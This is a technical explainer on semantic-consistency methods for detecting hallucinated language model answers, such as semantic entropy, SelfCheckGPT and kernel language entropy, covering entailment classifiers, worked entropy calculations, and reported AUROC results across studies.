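# Semantic consistency checks for detecting hallucinated language model outputs

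## What agreement between sampled answers can show

A semantic consistency check is a way of finding statements that a language model has made up. The system asks the model the same question several times, a second program compares the meanings of the answers, and the system treats disagreement as a warning. If five answers name the same city in different words, the system returns the answer. If they name four different cities, it returns "I don't know" or passes the question to a search engine or a person. The best-known version comes from a group at Oxford. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) introduced it, and *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) extended it to newer models and longer texts. Measuring disagreement requires no reference answers or labelled examples of errors, so the check also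 works on questions whose answers its users don't know.

### Why one question gets several answers

A large language model assigns probabilities to continuations of a text. It works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, often three or four characters long. Given a question, the model computes a probability for every possible next token. The system picks one and appends it, the model computes a fresh set of probabilities, and so on until the system picks a token that marks the end. The probability of a whole answer $s$ to a question $x$ is the product of these steps:

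$$P(s \mid x) = \prod_i P(s_i \mid s_{<i}, x)$$

Greedy decoding always picks the most probable next token, so the same question always gets the same answer. Sampling draws each token at random according to the model's probabilities, so the answer depends on the random seed, the number that starts the random generator. Lowering a setting called temperature concentrates the draws on the most probable tokens. Farquhar and colleagues drew ten answers per question at temperature 1 to measure disagreement. They drew one more at temperature 0.1 to represent the model's best answer, and marked that one right or wrong.

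Sampling is useful even when a model supplies probabilities, because the model assigns them to strings of words, and many strings can state the same fact. Kuhn and colleagues illustrate this with the question "What is the capital of France?" Suppose a model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.5, "Rome" 0.4 and "London" 0.1. The entropy of that distribution is 0.94. Entropy is zero when one outcome has all the probability, and it grows as the probability spreads out. If "It's Paris" replaces "Rome", the entropy is still 0.94 because there are still three different strings, but most of the uncertainty is now about phrasing. If the two Paris answers are counted as one, the entropy drops to 0.33. Length also distorts the probabilities. Each extra token multiplies a string's probability by a number no greater than one, so a long answer tends to look improbable whatever its content.

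Word-level probabilities can also err in the other direction. *Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026) reports a multiple-choice question on which Qwen 0.5B, a very small model, gave the wrong option, D, with a token entropy of 0.000. Five sampled answers to the same question were D, A, B, D and C. A model that puts nearly all its probability on D should produce D nearly every time, so the samples presumably came from looser settings. Still, a system that checked only token entropy would have passed the wrong answer.

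### Confabulation and consistent error

A hallucination is a fluent model output that is false or unsupported. Hallucinations have very different causes, and Farquhar and colleagues single out one kind, which they call confabulation. A confabulation is a wrong answer that is also arbitrary, meaning that it changes with details that should not matter, such as the random seed. Their example is the question "What is the target of Sotorasib?" Sotorasib is a cancer drug that targets a mutant protein called KRAS G12C. Given identical instructions each time, the model sometimes answered G12C and sometimes G12D, which is a different mutation. A reader who saw only the second answer would have no reason to doubt it. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, a blog post from OATML, the group behind the research, turns the definition into a practical test, which is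 to ask again with a new seed and see whether the answer changes.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) explain how such answers can arise in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the true date is in autumn. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model cannot work one out from the others, and 364 of the 365 possible dates are wrong. From this, they derive that if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear there exactly once, a model should be expected to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after its first stage of training. Later training could in principle teach it to abstain, but most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that always guesses therefore outscores an otherwise identical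 model that abstains when uncertain. This is a good reason to handle abstention in a separate step outside the model.

Other errors stay the same when the seed changes. A model may have learned a common misconception from its training data, or a faulty way of reasoning, and so gives the same wrong answer every time. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) call an error self-consistent only if the greedy answer is wrong and all 15 sampled answers mean the same as the greedy one. A single differing sample makes the error inconsistent, even though consistency is a matter of degree. Kalai and colleagues also asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten trials it returned either 2 or 3, when the correct answer is 1. This is a confabulation by the seed test because the answer changes, but its cause looks more like a systematic failure to count letters.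 A consistency check would detect some of the disagreement, though less than with the birthdays.

### Entailment, and where the classifiers learned it

To judge whether two answers agree, a program needs a working definition of "means the same". The usual definition is based on entailment. One text, the premise, entails another, the hypothesis, if the hypothesis is true whenever the premise is. The premise contradicts the hypothesis if the hypothesis must be false whenever the premise is true, and the pair is neutral if neither holds. In *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015) gave their annotators an example whose premise is the photo caption "Two dogs are running through a field."

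- "There are animals outdoors" follows from it (entailment).
- "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" might be true (neutral).
- "The pets are sitting on a couch" cannot be true of the same photo (contradiction).

One sentence can entail another without the reverse being true. "Dogs are outdoors" entails "Animals are outdoors", but the animals could be cows. Kuhn and colleagues therefore count two answers as equivalent only if each entails the other, which is called bidirectional entailment. They attach the question to each answer before testing, because "Paris" by itself asserts nothing, but as a reply to "What is the capital of France?" it entails "The capital of France is Paris."

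The classifiers that make these judgements learned from large sets of sentence pairs written by people. Bowman and colleagues' set, SNLI, has 570,152 pairs, all based on photo captions. Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017) objected that captions describe simple visible scenes and so rarely involve time, belief or possibility. Their paper, *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, introduced MultiNLI (often MNLI), with 433,000 pairs from ten genres, including telephone calls, fiction and government reports. Training on one kind of text carried over poorly to the other. A model that labelled 86.7% of SNLI's test pairs correctly after training on SNLI labelled only 60.7% correctly after training on MultiNLI. Current classifiers are far stronger, but the sentences in both sets still differ from the ones a consistency check compares, which are a language model's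 replies to the same question.

People do not always agree on the labels either. In a check of about 57,000 SNLI pairs, all five annotators chose the same label for 58%, and at least three did for 98%. They disagree partly because it can be unclear whether two sentences describe the same event. "A boat sank in the Pacific Ocean" and "A boat sank in the Atlantic Ocean" contradict each other if they describe the same sinking, but are neutral if they describe different ones. SNLI addresses this by tying both sentences to one photo. In a consistency check, the question has to provide that shared context, so a classifier that compares answers without the question has no basis for deciding whether they refer to the same thing.

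### Answering, abstaining and keeping score

*Selective Generation for Controllable Language Models* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2023) describes the decision that the check informs. In selective generation, a selection rule uses the question and the model's answer to determine whether the system returns that answer or "I don't know". The simplest rule is a threshold on a score. Developers choose the threshold using a calibration set, a batch of held-out questions whose answers are already labeled right or wrong.

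Coverage is the share of questions the system answers (Lee and colleagues call it selection efficiency), and the false discovery rate is the share of those answers that are wrong. If a system is asked 100 questions, answers 60 and gets 6 of those wrong, its coverage is 60% and its false discovery rate is 10%. With a stricter threshold, it might answer 40 and get 2 wrong, for 40% coverage and a 5% false discovery rate. Neither measure means much alone, because a system can avoid wrong answers by declining every question.

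To compare scores before choosing a threshold, researchers mostly use AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a score ranks a random wrong answer as more suspect than a random right one. For example, if two wrong answers have suspicion scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three right answers have 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the wrong answer has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs of one wrong and one right answer. The AUROC is therefore 5/6, or about 0.83. Random scores would give 0.5 on average. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so a system that uses a score with a good AUROC can still have a very high false discovery rate if the threshold is too lax or the model is wrong most of the time.

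### Comparing answers and grading them

This set-up requires two different judgements about whether texts agree. The comparison classifier compares the model's answers with each other on every question a user asks, and its results determine the score. The correctness judge marks an answer right or wrong by comparing it with a reference answer, so it can run only where a reference exists, which in practice means test sets and calibration sets. Its results determine where the threshold is set and how good the system appears to be. The judge may be a person, a model or a simple rule. For computer code, *Towards Functional Correctness of Code Models with Selective Generation* (2025) uses automatically generated unit tests instead of a reference answer.

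In their main question-answering experiments, Farquhar and colleagues used GPT-3.5 to decide whether sampled answers entailed each other and GPT-4 to decide whether the low-temperature answer meant the same as the reference. Lee and colleagues used one entailment model for both tasks. To score an answer, they treated it as the hypothesis and each of the other samples as a premise, then averaged how well the samples supported it. To grade an answer that no person had labelled, they used it as the premise and the reference as the hypothesis, and took the model's output as the label, called a pseudo-label. Both steps measured support as one minus the probability of contradiction, so a pair could score high even when the premise neither supported nor contradicted the hypothesis.

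Using the same model to compare answers and to grade them saves work, but both steps can then make the same mistake. OATML describes a case in which the comparison step treated "brain" and "central nervous system" as the same answer to a question about which organ encephalitis inflames, although they are different answers in that context. A separate judge could still mark "central nervous system" wrong, and the mistake would show up in the measured error rate. If the comparison model also graded the answers, it might well make the same mistake, and the test would record a correct answer with high agreement.

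### The two assumptions

The method assumes that invented answers vary from sample to sample, and that the comparison classifier can tell when they do.

If a question has exactly one right answer and two sampled answers contradict each other, at least one of them is wrong, whichever model produced them. Agreement between samples is only evidence that the answer is correct, because ten matching samples can all be false. The strength of that evidence depends on how often the model repeats the same error across samples.

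Kuhn and colleagues found that a model's sampled answers varied more in meaning when it was wrong, but the difference was much smaller on one dataset than on another. They drew ten answers per question from a 30-billion-parameter model and counted the distinct meanings. On the trivia questions in TriviaQA, the average was 3.89 meanings for questions the model answered wrongly and 1.89 for those it answered correctly. On CoQA, where the model has a passage to read from, the averages were 1.77 and 1.27. An average of 1.77 means that for at least 23% of the wrongly answered CoQA questions, all ten answers had the same meaning. Some of these answers may have been correct, because the study judged correctness by a crude word-overlap rule, but counting meanings cannot detect the ones that were wrong.

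Chen, Da and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, make this their main criticism of the whole family of methods, which they describe as unsupervised clustering. The score measures how tightly a model's answers group together, and answers that agree closely can still be false. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) likewise starts from models that repeat one wrong answer across samples, and *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports an AUROC of only 0.58 for semantic entropy, the Oxford group's score, on questions chosen to elicit common misconceptions. Farquhar and colleagues had already acknowledged that their method does not guarantee factuality. The criticism rules out treating a low score as proof that an answer is true, but it does much less to weaken the case for using a high score as a warning.

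The second assumption got less attention for some years. In *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026) divide every check of this kind into a step that compares answers pair by pair and a step that combines the comparisons into one number. They argue that researchers kept refining the second step while using ready-made tools for the first. They tested such tools on pairs chosen to expose weaknesses. Entailment classifiers gave a mean similarity of only 0.29 to correct answers of very different length, such as "It is Paris." and a longer sentence with the same meaning. General-purpose text encoders, which turn each answer into a vector and compare the vectors, made the opposite error and scored contradictory answers at 0.91. On ordinary samples, however, Kuhn and colleagues checked their entailment classifier by hand and found it right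 92.7% of the time on TriviaQA and 95.5% on CoQA.

Even a few per cent matters, because the two kinds of mistake have opposite effects on the decision to answer. In Farquhar and colleagues' experiments, a model asked when BSkyB launched its digital service gave "1998" in some samples and "1 October 1998" in others. The full date entails the year but not vice versa, so the classifier put them in separate groups and the check flagged a correct answer as a likely confabulation. Splits like this reduce coverage. When the classifier instead merges answers that differ, as with the brain and the central nervous system, the score drops, the system may answer when it should have abstained, and the false discovery rate rises.

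## How to score agreement among sampled answers

After the comparison classifier has judged which answers match, the system has to turn those judgements into a score. Semantic entropy, one such score, measures how widely the sampled answers are spread across different meanings. Kuhn and colleagues compute it by sampling answers, grouping them by meaning, and taking the entropy of the groups.

### Semantic entropy step by step

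Sampling must be random enough for the answers to disagree. At a temperature near zero, the entropy will usually be zero whether or not the model has the relevant knowledge. Raising the temperature makes the answers more varied but less accurate. Kuhn and colleagues got their best AUROC on TriviaQA at an intermediate temperature of 0.5. Farquhar and colleagues used temperature 1, but at each step they kept at most the 50 most probable tokens and dropped the least likely ones beyond 90% of the total probability. They did not find the method particularly sensitive to these settings.

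Suppose ten sampled answers to "What is the capital of Australia?" are all worded differently, but seven name Canberra, two name Sydney and one names Melbourne. The first answer starts a group. The program compares each later answer with the first member of each existing group in turn, and adds it to the first group where the two answers entail each other. An answer that matches no group starts its own. If the answers arrive in that order, this takes 11 comparisons, while comparing every pair would take 45.

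The shortcut assumes that if A matches B and B matches C, then A matches C. Real classifiers sometimes break this rule. Suppose a classifier matches A with B and B with C, but not A with C. If B comes first, all three answers land in one group and the entropy is zero. If A comes first, C ends up alone and the entropy is 0.64. Li and Du (2026), in *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, object to this dependence on order. Such conflicts seem to be rare when answers are very short. Kunitomo-Jacquin, Marrese-Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Evidential Semantic Entropy for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, looked for them in sets of five brief answers to TriviaQA questions. For every 1,000 questions, they found about 6 to 12 pairs that shared a group without entailing each other, and 24 to 28 pairs that entailed each other but were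 in different groups.

The last step adds up the probabilities of the answers in each group $C_i$, rescales the totals so that they sum to one, and computes their entropy:

$$P(C_i \mid x) = \frac{\sum_{s \in C_i} P(s \mid x)}{\sum_j \sum_{s \in C_j} P(s \mid x)}, \qquad \mathrm{SE}(x) = -\sum_i P(C_i \mid x)\,\log P(C_i \mid x)$$

Farquhar and colleagues correct for length by replacing each answer's total log-probability with the average over its tokens. They concede that this has little theoretical justification, though it has worked in practice.

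Many commercial models return text without probabilities. For these there is a discrete version, which replaces $P(C_i \mid x)$ with the share of sampled answers in the group. For the Australian example it gives

$$-(0.7 \ln 0.7 + 0.2 \ln 0.2 + 0.1 \ln 0.1) \approx 0.80$$

The entropy is in nats because it is calculated with natural logarithms. If every wording counted as a different answer, the entropy would be $\ln 10$, or 2.30 nats, the highest value ten samples can produce. If all ten answers named Canberra, the entropy would be zero.

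Counting answers and using their probabilities can give quite different numbers. In *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification of Hallucinations in LLMs*, Vipulanandan, Premaratne and Sarkar (2026) use the example of ten answers to the question "Which oil producer is a close ally of the United States?" Five were "Saudi Arabia" and the other five each named a different country. Counting answers gives 1.50 nats. Using probabilities, they get 0.22 in base-10 logarithms, which is 0.52 nats. But they add the probability of the string "Saudi Arabia" five times, once for each draw, and the formula should include each distinct string only once. Adding it once gives 1.24 nats. Anyone who copies a threshold from another implementation should therefore check how that implementation treats repeated answers.

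The choice between the versions matters much less when ranking questions. In Kunitomo-Jacquin and colleagues' detailed results for Llama 2 7B and Falcon 40B, the discrete version's AUROC is always within 0.02 of the full version's.

Grouping errors directly change the score. If one of the seven Canberra answers is "Canberra, in the Australian Capital Territory" and it gets its own group, like the full date in the BSkyB example, the entropy rises from 0.80 to 1.09. With a threshold of 1 nat, the system would then abstain because of the extra detail in one correct answer. If the classifier instead wrongly matched both Sydney answers with Canberra, the entropy would fall to 0.33.

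### Rating the answer instead of the question

Semantic entropy is a single score for each question, so in the Australian example it is 0.80 whether the system returns "Canberra" or "Sydney". Lin, Trivedi and Sun (2023), in *Generating with Confidence*, therefore distinguish uncertainty, which depends only on the question, from confidence, which also depends on the particular answer. They found that confidence more reliably predicted whether a given answer was correct.

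The self-consistency score is a measure of confidence in this sense. Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023), in *SelfCheckGPT*, take the response that the user would see, draw $N$ more responses to the same prompt, and check each sentence of the first response against every extra one. One version works much like Lee and colleagues' score, with the extra response $S^n$ as premise and the sentence $r_i$ as hypothesis, but averages the probability of contradiction itself:

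$$S(i) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} P(\text{contradict} \mid r_i, S^n)$$

A high value means the sentence is suspect, so one minus this value measures support. If the classifier is always certain and right, the ten Australian samples give "Canberra" a support score of 0.7, "Sydney" 0.2 and "Melbourne" 0.1.

If the other three answers named three different cities, the support for "Canberra" would still be 0.7, but the entropy would rise to 0.94 because it also depends on how the remaining answers are spread. Neither measure is better in general. Support is mainly useful when a system is going to return one particular answer, while entropy may be more useful for deciding whether to look something up, since it reflects how scattered the model's answers are.

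Some questions also have more than one acceptable answer. Lin and colleagues give the example of asking which year the Philadelphia Eagles won their latest Super Bowl, as of 2023. The game took place in February 2018 but belonged to the 2017 season. If a model alternates between the two years, the entropy is high and each year appears in only about half the samples, although neither answer is really wrong.

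Manakul and colleagues' formula leaves out the classifier's neutral class and splits the probability between entailment and contradiction. If an extra response doesn't mention the fact, the score therefore depends on which of those two classes is stronger. Another version prompts a language model to judge whether the extra response supports the sentence, and counts "yes" as 0, "no" as 1 and anything else as 0.5. With this version, a missing fact should count against the sentence.

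The prompted version checks only whether each sample supports the answer, not the reverse. A sample that adds "in the Australian Capital Territory" still supports a plain "Canberra", so the split that raised the entropy doesn't lower the plain answer's support. But if the system is about to return the longer answer, the six plain samples don't support the added detail, and its support could be as low as 0.1.

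To test the scores, Manakul and colleagues had GPT-3 write 238 Wikipedia-style passages, mostly about people. Annotators labeled all 1,908 sentences and found errors in about 73% of them. The researchers measured detection by the area under the precision-recall curve, which combines precision (the share of flagged sentences that contain errors) and recall (the share of sentences with errors that the check flags). Random flagging would score 73.0 on these passages. With 20 extra responses, the entailment version scored 92.5 and the prompted version 93.4, while the best method based on GPT-3's token probabilities scored 87.5.

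For whole passages, the prompted score had a correlation of 0.78 with human ratings. The correlation rose to 0.86 when the same prompt was used to check the passages against the opening paragraph of the real Wikipedia article instead of the extra samples. Extra samples are a useful substitute for a reference text, but a reference text is better where one exists.

### Using degrees of similarity

Grouping answers requires a yes-or-no decision about every pair. Nikitin, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Kernel Language Entropy*, point out that semantic entropy therefore treats "apple" as being as different from "granny smith" as from "house". Graded scores are instead computed from a table of pairwise similarities, usually taken from the entailment classifier's probabilities. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) covers five such scores. Two average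 the similarities in some way, and three use the eigenvalues or eigenvectors of a matrix built from them.

The simplest is one minus the average similarity. Let $W$ be an $m \times m$ matrix whose entry $w_{ij}$ is the similarity of answers $i$ and $j$, averaged over both directions, and let $D$ be the diagonal matrix of its row totals. The score, in the form that *CSS* (2024) gives, is

$$U_{\text{Deg}} = \frac{\operatorname{trace}(mI - D)}{m^2}$$

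If the Australian answers have a similarity of 1 within a city and 0 between cities, the matrix contains $49 + 4 + 1 = 54$ ones out of 100 entries, so the score is 0.46. That is also the chance that two answers drawn from the ten, with replacement, name different cities. The average of a single row measures support for that row's answer. For "Canberra" it is 0.7, which is also the self-consistency score when every similarity is 0 or 1.

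Vipulanandan and colleagues replace ordinary entropy with quadratic Rényi entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the sum of the squared group shares. For Australia this is $-\ln 0.54$, or 0.62. If the shares are calculated from counts instead of probabilities, this entropy depends on the same sum as the average-similarity score, so the two scores rank questions identically and have the same AUROC, even though they are derived very differently.

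Lin and colleagues use eigenvalues to get a fractional count of meanings. They form the normalised Laplacian $L = I - D^{-1/2} W D^{-1/2}$, a standard tool for finding clusters in a network, and compute

$$U_{\text{EigV}} = \sum_k \max(0,\, 1 - \lambda_k)$$

where the $\lambda_k$ are the eigenvalues of $L$. With all-or-nothing similarities, each group contributes one eigenvalue of zero and the rest equal one, so the sum is simply the number of groups, which is three for the Australian answers. Partial similarity gives values in between. Two answers with a similarity of 0.5 count as 1.33 meanings.

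Kernel language entropy goes a step further and generalises semantic entropy itself. Nikitin and colleagues give each pair of answers a weight: in each direction, entailment adds 1, neutral adds 0.5 and contradiction adds 0. The two BSkyB answers, "1998" and "1 October 1998", would get 1.5 out of 2. A function called the heat kernel, $e^{-tL}$ with $L = D - W$, then spreads similarity along chains of related answers. After rescaling, the eigenvalues of the resulting matrix $K$ are non-negative and sum to one, so they can go into the entropy formula like probabilities:

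$$\mathrm{KLE}(x) = -\sum_k \lambda_k \log \lambda_k$$

A matrix with a separate block for each group recovers semantic entropy. In the Australian example, the Canberra block is a $7 \times 7$ square filled with 0.1, and its only non-zero eigenvalue is 0.7. The other blocks contribute eigenvalues of 0.2 and 0.1, so the entropy is again 0.80. Graded similarities give intermediate values. Two equally frequent answers have an entropy of 0.69 if they are in separate groups and 0 if they are in the same group. If their similarity in the matrix is 0.75, the eigenvalues are 0.875 and 0.125, and the entropy is 0.38.

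This helps when two answers differ only in detail, but it can hide a real conflict. Nikitin and colleagues illustrate the method with a model that wavers between "Kolmogorov" and "Laplace", and treat the lower score for these related answers as an advantage. If a question has one correct name, the score should not be lower, because the two answers are incompatible however similar the mathematicians are. The two mutations in the Sotorasib example are also incompatible, although they differ by only one letter.

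How much this matters depends on where the similarities come from. *CSS* keeps the Laplacian formulas but takes similarities from the text encoder of CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. That looks risky, because general-purpose encoders gave contradictory answers high similarity scores in Hoche and colleagues' tests. Li and Du multiply an encoder's similarity by an entailment score, so a pair gets a high weight only if it scores well on both.

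*Improved Confidence Estimates for Black-Box Large Language Models* (2026) points out that semantic entropy, the Laplacian scores and a kernel score can all use one matrix of entailment probabilities. A system that has calculated one of them can therefore calculate and combine the rest with almost no extra computation. However, the scores also share the classifier's mistakes. If the matrix records "Sydney" as equivalent to "Canberra", every score built on it will be too low, and combining them won't reveal the error.

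### The 2024 test and later results

Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on 30 combinations of six models and five datasets. The models were versions of LLaMA 2 Chat, Falcon Instruct and Mistral Instruct with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The questions covered trivia, general knowledge, life sciences, real Google searches and school arithmetic, with 400 test questions from each dataset. The models answered each question in one sentence. The researchers withheld the source passages that come with some of the datasets, because the models made too few mistakes to study when given them.

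Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for plain entropy over wordings, 0.698 for P(True), and 0.687 for a classifier trained on the model's internal activations. P(True) is the probability the model assigns to "true" when asked whether its main answer is true, given a prompt that contains its own sampled answers and up to 20 solved examples. Semantic entropy stayed between 0.78 and 0.81 across model families and sizes. The test counted every wrong answer as an error to detect, including those the model gave consistently, so Farquhar and colleagues regard the result as a lower bound on how well semantic entropy detects confabulations.

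The advantage over plain entropy makes sense, since sentence-length answers leave a lot of room for rewording. The advantage over asking the model has held up less well. Farquhar and colleagues had already noticed that P(True) improved with model size. In Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian (2025), in *Hallucination Detection on a Budget*, it did worse than chance for Llama 2 7B on all four datasets, but came within 0.05 of discrete semantic entropy on all four for Mistral Small, a 24-billion-parameter model from January 2025. Results on TriviaQA show how much the comparison varies:

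| Study | Model | Samples | Discrete semantic entropy (AUROC) | P(True) (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ciosek and colleagues | Llama 2 7B Chat | 5 | 0.73 | 0.44 |
| Ciosek and colleagues | Mistral Small 24B | 5 | 0.69 | 0.65 |
| Nikitin and colleagues | Llama 2 70B Chat | 10 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| Nikitin and colleagues | Falcon 40B Instruct | 10 | 0.79 | 0.72 |
| Kunitomo-Jacquin and colleagues | Llama 2 13B Chat | 5 | 0.75 | 0.82 |

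The studies use different prompts and correctness judges, so differences between rows don't mean much. Within rows, semantic entropy usually scores highest, but not by enough to establish that it is the best method. With Llama 2 70B Chat, Nikitin and colleagues found that P(True) scored higher than semantic entropy on all four of their other datasets.

The evidence for graded similarity is mixed too. Nikitin and colleagues tested 60 combinations of models and datasets, and kernel language entropy beat the earlier methods in most of them. With Llama 2 70B Chat, it raised AUROC from 0.77 to 0.84 on TriviaQA and from 0.62 to 0.76 on arithmetic. When Kunitomo-Jacquin and colleagues asked for the briefest possible answers, the gain nearly disappeared. With Llama 2 7B, the two methods were within 0.01 of each other on all four datasets. Answers of one or two words probably have little partial overlap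 for a graded score to measure.

None of these experiments used a model close to the strongest ones of late 2026. Vipulanandan and colleagues ran 116 experiments on models with at most 13 billion parameters, and they warn that detection rates and the kinds of hallucination could differ in much larger models. The 2024 figure of 0.790 is best read as a result about the open models of that time.

### How many answers to sample

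Drawing ten samples requires ten extra generations for every question, which Ciosek and colleagues consider too much computation for many uses. Comparing the answers takes less computation. The entailment model that Kuhn and colleagues used compares a pair in less time than the main model takes to generate one token, but the number of pairs can grow with the square of the number of answers. Using a large prompted model for the comparisons would take considerably more computation.

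With few samples, the score often misses disagreement by chance. If a model's answers are 70% Canberra, 20% Sydney and 10% Melbourne, two samples will agree, giving an entropy of zero, 54% of the time. Five samples will all agree 17% of the time and ten only 3%, so extra samples soon add little. Kuhn and colleagues found that fewer than 20 samples were often enough. When Manakul and colleagues cut the prompted version of SelfCheckGPT from 20 extra responses to 4, its correlation with human ratings fell only from 0.78 to 0.76.

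Small samples also miss some meanings altogether, and the usual calculation discards the evidence that they are missing. Kunitomo-Jacquin and colleagues use the question of whose coronation William Walton wrote the march *Crown Imperial* for. Suppose five sampled strings, which form four groups, have a combined probability of 0.8. If each string were half as probable, the total would be 0.4, and the model would give some other answer 60% of the time. The usual calculation rescales both totals to one, so the semantic entropy is 1.07 nats in both cases.

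Their alternative, evidential semantic entropy, keeps the missing probability and divides it equally among the possible meanings, including a catch-all for anything unseen. It also splits the probability of a vague answer such as "Queen Elizabeth", giving half to Elizabeth II and half to any other Queen Elizabeth, so the program doesn't have to treat the vague and the precise answer as either identical or unrelated. Converted from bits to nats, the scores for the two scenarios are 1.27 and 1.52.

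The probability missing from the samples can give a faint signal even when all the samples agree. When asked who created the fictional Sergeant Cuff, Falcon 40B answered Charles Dickens instead of Wilkie Collins, and the semantic entropy was zero. But the sampled strings accounted for only 80% of the probability, so the evidential score was 0.33 nats. The score was 0.20 nats for a question that the model answered correctly, also with zero semantic entropy.

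Across 40 combinations of models and datasets, the evidential score beat each of seven alternatives significantly more often than expected by chance. The gains were usually small, such as from 0.817 to 0.832 on TriviaQA with Llama 2 7B. The method needs the model's token probabilities and works only for short answers, because any particular long sentence is so improbable that nearly all the probability would count as missing.

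Ciosek and colleagues use Bayesian estimation to handle small samples. They start with a prior over the probabilities of the possible meanings, update it with the counts of sampled answers, and report the expected entropy. Suppose there are three possible meanings and every division of probability among them is equally likely beforehand. After two matching answers, the expected entropy is 0.78 nats, whereas simple counting gives zero. After ten matching answers, it falls to 0.47. In practice the number of possible meanings is unknown, so they learn a prior for it from 200 training questions. They also use the probability of each sampled string as a lower limit on the probability of its meaning. If the string "Canberra" has a probability of 0.6, its meaning must have a probability of at least 0.6.

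The estimate comes with a variance, so the system can keep drawing answers until the variance falls below a chosen level. Easy questions therefore get fewer samples than difficult ones. On average, this adaptive sampling needed 59% as many samples as the standard method to reach the same AUROC. The Bayesian estimate improves on counting most when there are few samples. For Llama 2 7B on TriviaQA, a fixed budget of two samples gave an AUROC of 0.74 with the Bayesian estimate and 0.67 with counting. With five samples, the figures were 0.76 and 0.73.

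The Bayesian estimate is often competitive even with a single sample, because a string with a probability near one leaves little probability for other meanings. The classifier also can't make a mistake, since it has no answers to compare. But an answer with many equally good wordings will look uncertain, because no single wording has a high probability. Each further sample reduces that problem but adds comparisons that the classifier can get wrong.

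## Choosing and auditing the classifier that compares answers

Every score described so far depends on the comparison classifier's judgements about which answers match. The classifier can put answers with the same meaning into different groups (a false split) or answers with different meanings into the same group (a false merge). In the Australian example, with seven answers for Canberra, two for Sydney and one for Melbourne, the correct entropy is 0.80 nats. The entropy rises to 1.61 if the classifier puts three of the Canberra answers each in its own group, and falls to 0.33 if it puts both Sydney answers in the Canberra group.

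Only the split would change the decision at a threshold of 1 nat, and only the merge would at 0.5 nats.

### Ways to compare two answers

Most of the systems described so far use an entailment model. Kuhn and colleagues chose DeBERTa-large, a text classifier fine-tuned on MultiNLI's sentence pairs. Because the model reads both answers together, a single changed word can change the label. But it needs a separate run for each direction of every pair, so 20 answers, which form 190 pairs, can take up to 380 runs. Each run is quick because the model is small. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (Pishehvar, Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) puts its size at about 400 million parameters, which is much smaller than most of the models whose answers it compares.

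A general-purpose language model can do the same job if the prompt explains it. Farquhar and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 the question and two possible answers, asked whether the first semantically entails the second, and told it to reply with entailment, contradiction or neutral. This takes as many runs as an entailment model, and each run uses a much larger model. However, developers can change the criterion by rewriting the prompt.

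A sentence encoder converts each answer into a vector separately, so 20 answers need only 20 runs. The program then compares the vectors by cosine similarity, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. Developers have to choose a similarity threshold for grouping answers. *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (2026), for example, uses LaBSE, an encoder that works across languages, and merges answers whose similarity is above 0.75.

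Hoche and colleagues timed the comparison step for 20 answers per question. The entailment model took 1.1 to 1.2 seconds, and a sentence encoder took 0.03 seconds. Comparing the answering model's hidden states (the internal numbers it computes while producing text) took 0.01 seconds but requires access to the model's internals.

| Classifier | What it measures | Work for 20 answers | Typical error |
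|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment model | Whether one answer follows from the other | Up to 380 runs of a small model | Splits answers that differ in detail, length or wording |
| Prompted language model | The relation that the prompt describes | Up to 380 runs of a large model | Splits on detail if the prompt asks about entailment |
| Sentence encoder | Overall similarity of the texts | 20 runs of a small model | Merges answers that differ only in the key fact |

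### Why the accuracy figures disagree

Kuhn and colleagues checked the entailment model by hand on 300 labelled samples from each dataset and put its accuracy at 92.7% on TriviaQA and 95.5% on CoQA. Their appendix gives 95.3% for CoQA, which corresponds to 286 correct out of 300. With 300 labels, the TriviaQA figure has a margin of error of about three percentage points.

These are good results, but they don't separate false splits from false merges, and high accuracy is easier to reach when most answers agree. If nine of ten answers match and one differs, 36 of the 45 pairs match, so a program that labeled every pair equivalent would be right 80% of the time. CoQA is close to this, since the average question had fewer than two distinct meanings among its ten answers.

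Farquhar and colleagues considered both entailment models and prompted language models, and chose GPT-3.5 because its judgements agreed well with those of human raters and led to good detection of confabulations. However, prompted models don't always match human judgement best. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) compares groupings from a prompted model, an entailment model and an encoder-based method with groupings made by human annotators. It gives six agreement figures for each method, ranging from 0.60 to 0.89 overall, and each method comes first on at least one.

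Hoche and colleagues' diagnostic tests gave much worse results, mainly because they chose difficult pairs. To test the entailment model, they took 20 sampled answers to each question, kept the correct ones, and paired the shortest with the longest. In a typical pair, one answer is just "Charles Darwin" and the other is a full sentence that also gives the year he published the book. Across 1,000 such pairs, the average entailment probability was 0.29. But the answers to a question could form as many as 190 pairs, and the test used only the one the model was most likely to misjudge. Kuhn and colleagues' labels come from more ordinary samples.

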